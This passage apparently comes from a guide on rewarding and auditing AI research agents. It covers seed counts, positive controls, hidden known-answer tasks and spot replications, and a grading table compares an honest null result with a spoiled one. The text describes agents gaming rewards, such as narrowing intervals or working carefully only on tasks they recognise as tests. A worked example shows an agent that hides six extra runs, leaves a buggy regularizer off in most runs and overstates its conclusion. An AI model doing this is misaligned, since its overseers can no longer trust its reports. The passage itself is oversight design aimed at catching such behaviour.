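The developer should reward the 14-seed study whatever its result, because careful experiments are sometimes inconclusive by chance. If the regularizer does nothing, the 14-seed design will give an interval that includes both 0 and 0.5 about 13% of the time. An agent that earned no reward in those cases would have a reason to make its interval look narrower. With three seeds, the result would be inconclusive about two-thirds of the time, so the developer should reject the three-seed plan at the start.

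A null result is informative only if the study's plan specifies the smallest effect that matters, as the regularizer plan does, however well the study is run. Dong's studies did not specify one, so Dong says that none of the intervals containing zero is evidence of no effect.

Poor execution requires other safeguards. A positive control tests whether the experiment can detect an effect that is known to exist. In the regularizer study, the control could be removing weight decay, which should lower accuracy. But if accuracy falls by three points, even a very noisy experiment will detect the drop, so passing the control is little evidence that the experiment could detect a gain of 0.5 points. A better control would have an effect close to the smallest one that matters. For example, if earlier runs showed that removing a tenth of the training images lowers accuracy by about half a point, the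 plan could require the agent to detect that loss with the same number of seeds.

Known-answer tasks test the agent rather than a single study. The developer mixes in methods that she already knows work or fail, without telling the agent which ones they are. Suppose she includes 20 methods that work, each with a plan that has 80% power. A careful agent should report about four null results among these. If it reports 12, carelessness or a systematic fault is a much better explanation than bad luck, because chance alone would produce 12 or more only about once in 10,000 times.

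These tasks work only if the agent cannot recognize them, since otherwise it could work carefully only on them. The developer also has to check her answer key. Eight of the 12 objections to Dong's supposedly clean packages were correct, but a developer who trusted her key would have counted all 12 as the auditor's mistakes.

Spot replications cover the studies whose answers nobody knows. The developer picks some finished studies at random and has a separate agent repeat them. Rerunning the original code with the same seeds takes little effort and can expose invented numbers, but it will reproduce any bug. The second agent should therefore write its own code from the locked plan for at least some of the repeats. If it finds a clear gain where the first agent found none, a person can compare the two programs.

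### Two null results on one grading sheet

Suppose two agents carry out the regularizer plan, which graders scored at 0.8. Both find almost no gain. The developer gives equal weight to the plan score, q, and the report score, r. She calculates r from five questions:

- Does the report include every planned analysis?
- Do its numbers match the log?
- Does it declare all departures?
- Does its conclusion follow the table in the plan?
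- Does it label exploratory findings?

| | Informative null | Spoiled null |
|---|---|---|
| Measured gain (90% interval) | 0.05 points (−0.27 to 0.37) | 0.02 points (−0.30 to 0.34) |
| Main runs in the log | 28, plus one repeat after a server failure | 28, plus six with no explanation |
| Declared departures | The repeated run | None |
| Baseline accuracy | Within 0.5 points of the published figure | Within 0.5 points of the published figure |
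| Effect of removing weight decay | Lower accuracy, as expected | Lower accuracy, as expected |
| Regularizer switched on | In all 14 runs | In five of 14 runs |
| Agent's conclusion | It does not help this classifier by enough to matter | It does not help image classifiers |
| Conclusion the plan allows | The same | None |
| Plan score, q | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Report score, r | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Adherence and checks, a | 1 | 0 |
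| Reward | 0.8 | 0 |

The first agent loses a fifth of its report score because it mentions a gain on animal pictures without saying that it had not planned to look for one. Its main result is still useful, since the developer can stop spending money on the regularizer for this classifier.

The second report has nearly the same main result. Its positive control passed, but that control tested weight decay, so it could not reveal the fault in the code for the new regularizer. The regularizer was active in only five runs, so a true gain of 0.5 points would have appeared as about 0.18 on average. The agent also did not declare the six extra runs, and it drew a conclusion about all image classifiers after testing only one.

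If the second agent had reported the fault itself, the developer should have let it amend the plan, fix the code and repeat the comparison with new seeds for a full reward.
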